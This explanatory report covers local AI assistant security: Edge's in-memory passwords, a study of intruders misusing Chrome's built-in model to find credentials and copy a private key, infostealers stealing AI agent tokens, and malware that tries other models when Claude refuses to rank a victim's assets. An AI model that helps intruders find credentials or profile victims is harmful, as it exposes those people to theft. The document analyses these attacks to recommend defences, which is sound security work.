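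In May 2026, a researcher showed that Edge decrypted all the user's saved passwords at startup and kept them readable in memory. Chrome decrypts a password only when the user asks to see it or fill it in. Microsoft first responded that an attacker would need to have compromised the device already, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Edge will load all your passwords into memory in plaintext*. Two weeks after the researcher's post, Malwarebytes' *Microsoft is changing Edge’s plaintext password behavior* (2026) reported that Microsoft would change the behaviour as a "defense-in-depth" measure.

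Microsoft's first response was consistent with its threat model, but the change was still a good idea because Edge can avoid leaving every password in memory all day, even though it can't keep malware out of that memory.

### Chrome's built-in model as an intruder's tool

Intruders often use trusted programs already on a computer, because programs they bring with them are more likely to set off an alarm. They could now use Chrome's built-in model the same way. In November, Fleshman and Lucas (2026), in *Living off the Local Model*, tested how useful the model would be to an intruder who had already broken into an ordinary user's account. Fleshman works at the US Army Cyber Institute and Lucas at the chip maker NVIDIA.

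A short program ran an agent loop on a laptop and sent its prompts to Gemini Nano. The model took about 1.4 seconds per prompt on the graphics chip and 3.7 seconds on the main processor.

They began by testing separate skills. For the search tasks, recall is the share of relevant files that the model found, and precision is the share of flagged files that were relevant. The F1 score combines the two, and a perfect score is 1.

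| Task | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find files that contain passwords or keys, among files with convincing decoys | 500 source-code files | Recall 0.93, precision 0.65 |
| Find the same kind of files among ordinary ones | Source code from the same projects | Recall 0.93, precision 0.90 |
| Detect any personal data in an email | Emails from the energy company Enron | F1 0.92 |
| Detect contact details, financial data or government ID numbers | The same emails | F1 0.74 |
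| Recognise what a photograph shows | 250 photographs in ten categories | 98% correct |
| Make the right tool call, or none if no tool fits | 840 questions from a public benchmark | 86% correct |

The model rarely missed a real credential, but it wrongly flagged about half of the decoys. Its recall was 0.93 and its precision was 0.65 on 500 files, split evenly between real credentials and decoys.

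Fleshman and Lucas argue that the test with ordinary files is closer to a real computer, where convincing decoys are less common. But credentials are also much rarer on a real disk than in a balanced test. If the model wrongly flagged one ordinary file in ten, and one file in a hundred held a credential, about nine in ten of its alerts would be false. An intruder would still have far fewer files to look through. The study doesn't compare the model with ordinary programs that search for passwords and keys, so it's unclear how much the model improves on them. The email scores are also less certain than they look, because another AI model supplied the correct answers.

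In the tool-calling test, the model was 90–92% accurate when one of the tools fitted the request. When none did, it correctly declined 75% of the time and otherwise made up a plausible call.

Fleshman and Lucas then combined these skills in a simulated operation. The model had to read a password from a photograph of a desk, open an encrypted archive, work out which of its five files contained a private key, and copy that file to another folder. When given only a general instruction to recover any credentials, it succeeded in 60% of trials. It could carry out each step, but it often repeated steps or didn't recognise when to copy the file.

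When the researchers gave it a numbered plan and the program kept a checklist of finished steps, it succeeded in 41 of 50 trials (82%). In two of the failures it copied a to-do list instead of the key. In the other seven it misread the password at first and then ran out of steps.

The plan made the task much easier by specifying where to find the password and what to do with it. A person who knew that much could have done the rest in a few minutes. The model would help an intruder more with a dull job, such as reading thousands of documents, or when there were many machines to search. The study tested one invented scenario on one laptop and reports no real attack that used Chrome's model.

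Fleshman and Lucas also told Google about two weaknesses in the check that requires a user's click before Chrome first downloads the model. Google marked the report "Won't Fix", which follows from the FAQ because the check protects users from websites and both weaknesses require a program that already runs as the user. The researchers object that this policy makes Chrome attractive to intruders, because Google may never fix the weaknesses that intruders rely on.

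### Is the exclusion sound?

Google is right not to promise protection it can't deliver. It did try to strengthen Chrome against local malware in late 2024 with App-Bound Encryption, which gives the cookie key to a separate process with more privileges than the user's programs. Island's *The Chromium Security Paradox* (2025) reports that researchers and attackers got around it within a couple of months.

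Island also searched Chromium's bug tracker for reports that linked to the FAQ's explanation of local attacks, and found more than 400 over eight years. Google had marked fewer than 30 of them as fixed. Island sells a browser to employers as an answer to this problem, so it has an interest in making the gap look large. It acknowledges that its count includes duplicates and false positives. The figures show that Google applies its exclusion consistently, but not that another browser could protect an account that malware already controls.

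The case against excluding malware on the device is stronger for a local agent than for an ordinary browser, because the agent makes a break-in more valuable to an attacker. In February 2026, Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen data, reported that an infostealer (malware that collects passwords, cookies and other valuable files) had taken the files of the personal agent OpenClaw from an infected computer. They included a token for the agent's gateway, the private key that identified the device, and memory files that probably contained daily logs of the owner's activities and messages.

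The infostealer had no special code for OpenClaw and swept up files that looked valuable. Hudson Rock predicted that criminals would soon write dedicated modules for AI agents. By October, infostealers were targeting AI credentials specifically. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reports on malware that can steal the API keys and tokens of several coding assistants. *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s’intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude* (Boero, 2026) describes malware called Aokigahara that targets login sessions for Claude, ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. Most of these credentials give access to cloud services, but a program that can copy them can also copy the note-taking assistant's database.

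Such infections are common enough to matter. On August 2, 2026, criminals gave away a batch of stolen data on the messaging service Telegram to advertise their paid subscriptions. Okta, which makes login software, found 5,871 folders in it, each from a different infected machine. One victim had downloaded a fake copy of a computer game.

### What a provider can cut off

Some malware already uses language models, but it generally has to call them over the internet. Help Net Security's *AI-powered infostealer picks out the most profitable parts of your stolen data* (2026) describes one example, VOLTA-AUTODOXER. It collects information about the victim, such as their home address, employer and food deliveries, and sends it to Claude Opus 4.6 with a request to rank the victim's assets by how easily someone could turn them into money. If Claude refuses, the malware tries Kimi K2 and then Gemini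 2.5 Flash.

The malware's author evidently expected refusals, and the providers can also cancel the attacker's API key. They can't stop an intruder this way if the intruder uses the model already on the victim's disk, because that model doesn't need a key.

A provider can also limit the damage after a theft. In August 2026, Anthropic found that criminals were using infostealers to take over Claude accounts and use up their paid allowances. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Warning* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed the affected users out everywhere, removed their stored payment cards, refunded unauthorised charges and warned them that the malware might still be on their computers and could steal their next login.

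The developer of a local agent can't do any of this. But even a cloud provider has only a partial remedy for stolen data, because signing a thief out doesn't recover conversations the thief has already copied. Having no provider therefore matters more when the thief wants to keep using something, such as a paid account or a model, than when the thief wants the user's notes.

The developer should therefore list malware that runs as the user among the threats the assistant doesn't promise to prevent. ViewGraph's *Threat Model*, written for a small tool that captures web pages for coding agents, ranks local malware fourth among the likely attackers and states that such malware is outside the tool's boundary. Users can then understand what the tool does not protect them from. But a developer who can't prevent a break-in can still do a lot to limit what the attacker gets from it.

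### Keeping less and locking it

The most reliable way to limit what malware can steal is to store less data. If the note-taking assistant deletes conversations after 30 days, malware that arrives after two years of steady use finds about 4% of what it would otherwise have found. The developer can let users mark the few conversations they want to keep. The assistant also doesn't need to save the full text of the order page once it has recorded the delivery date.

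Locking the database with a passphrase protects better against malware that runs once than against malware that stays on the computer. VOLTA-AUTODOXER deletes itself after it has run, so if malware like it arrives while the assistant is locked, it gets only encrypted notes. Malware that stays can wait for the user to type the passphrase. In its documentation for Edge's password manager, Microsoft similarly says that master passwords shorten the time during which data is exposed but that malware can record the keystrokes. The developer therefore shouldn't advertise locking as a defence against malware in general.

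An extension agent's powers need limits too. A confirmation box in its panel protects against websites and other extensions, but malware with the user's full rights can get past it. Denying the agent access to sites it doesn't need, such as the user's bank, helps more, although the malware may still be able to steal the bank's login cookie from the browser.

Websites can make stolen cookies less useful. Bawa (2026) announced in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* that Device Bound Session Credentials were available to all Chrome users on Windows. A website that adopts this feature ties a login to a key on the user's device, so a thief who copies the cookie to another computer can't keep using it for long. The feature protects the accounts that an extension agent can reach, but it doesn't protect the notes on the disk or stop malware from using an account on the victim's own computer.

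### Turning the model off and reporting its use

Employers can prevent some misuse of the built-in model with enterprise policies, browser settings that an administrator controls. Fleshman and Lucas compared four of these policies in Chrome.

| Policy | What the administrator turns off | Does it block the model? | What legitimate users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| `BuiltInAIAPIsEnabled` | The interfaces through which pages use the model | Yes | Web apps that rely on the model |
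| `GenAILocalFoundationalModelSettings` | The model itself, including any copy already on the disk | Yes | Chrome's features that run on the device |
| `RemoteDebuggingAllowed` | Control of Chrome by other programs | Not reliably | Browser automation |
| `DeveloperToolsAvailability` | Chrome's developer tools | Not reliably | Developer tools |

A new installation of Chrome has none of these restrictions. According to Microsoft's policy documentation, Edge also lets websites use the built-in AI interfaces unless an administrator disables them. Windows Report's *You Can Now Block Automatic AI Model Downloads in Edge and Chrome* says the policy for removing the model works in both browsers and takes effect without a restart.

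Fleshman and Lucas recommend that organisations turn the model off if they don't need it, and otherwise treat it like PowerShell, the command-line tool that comes with Windows, which administrators use every day and intruders often misuse. This is sensible advice for a company, but it is harder to follow for someone at home who uses the note-taking assistant, because removing the built-in model also stops the assistant from working. If the developer supplies a separate model, the assistant will keep working, but an intruder may be able to use that model too.

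These policies don't completely stop an intruder. The Chromium project generally doesn't treat enterprise policies as a security boundary against the local user, except on ChromeOS, where the browser and the operating system are more closely connected. An intruder could also copy their own model onto the machine, but transferring several gigabytes takes time, and security software might detect it.

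If an organisation keeps the model, it needs a way to find out who is using it. Network monitoring won't show this, so a security team has to look for signs on the computer itself. Fleshman and Lucas suggest watching for unusual ways of starting Chrome, but they haven't tested this on a real organisation's logs, and ordinary automation might set off false alarms.

They also ask browser makers to report model use to administrators, including which websites open sessions and how often. The browser should send these reports off the machine promptly, because malware might alter records kept there. A company could easily use the reports to spy on its staff, so they should contain the site, the time and the number of requests, but no prompts or answers. Administrators could still notice suspicious activity without the text, such as a burst of several thousand requests at three in the morning.

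For people without an administrator, Fleshman and Lucas suggest that the browser show when the model is running, as it already does for the camera and microphone. This would probably do more to expose websites that use the model secretly than to expose malware, which may run when nobody is looking at the screen.
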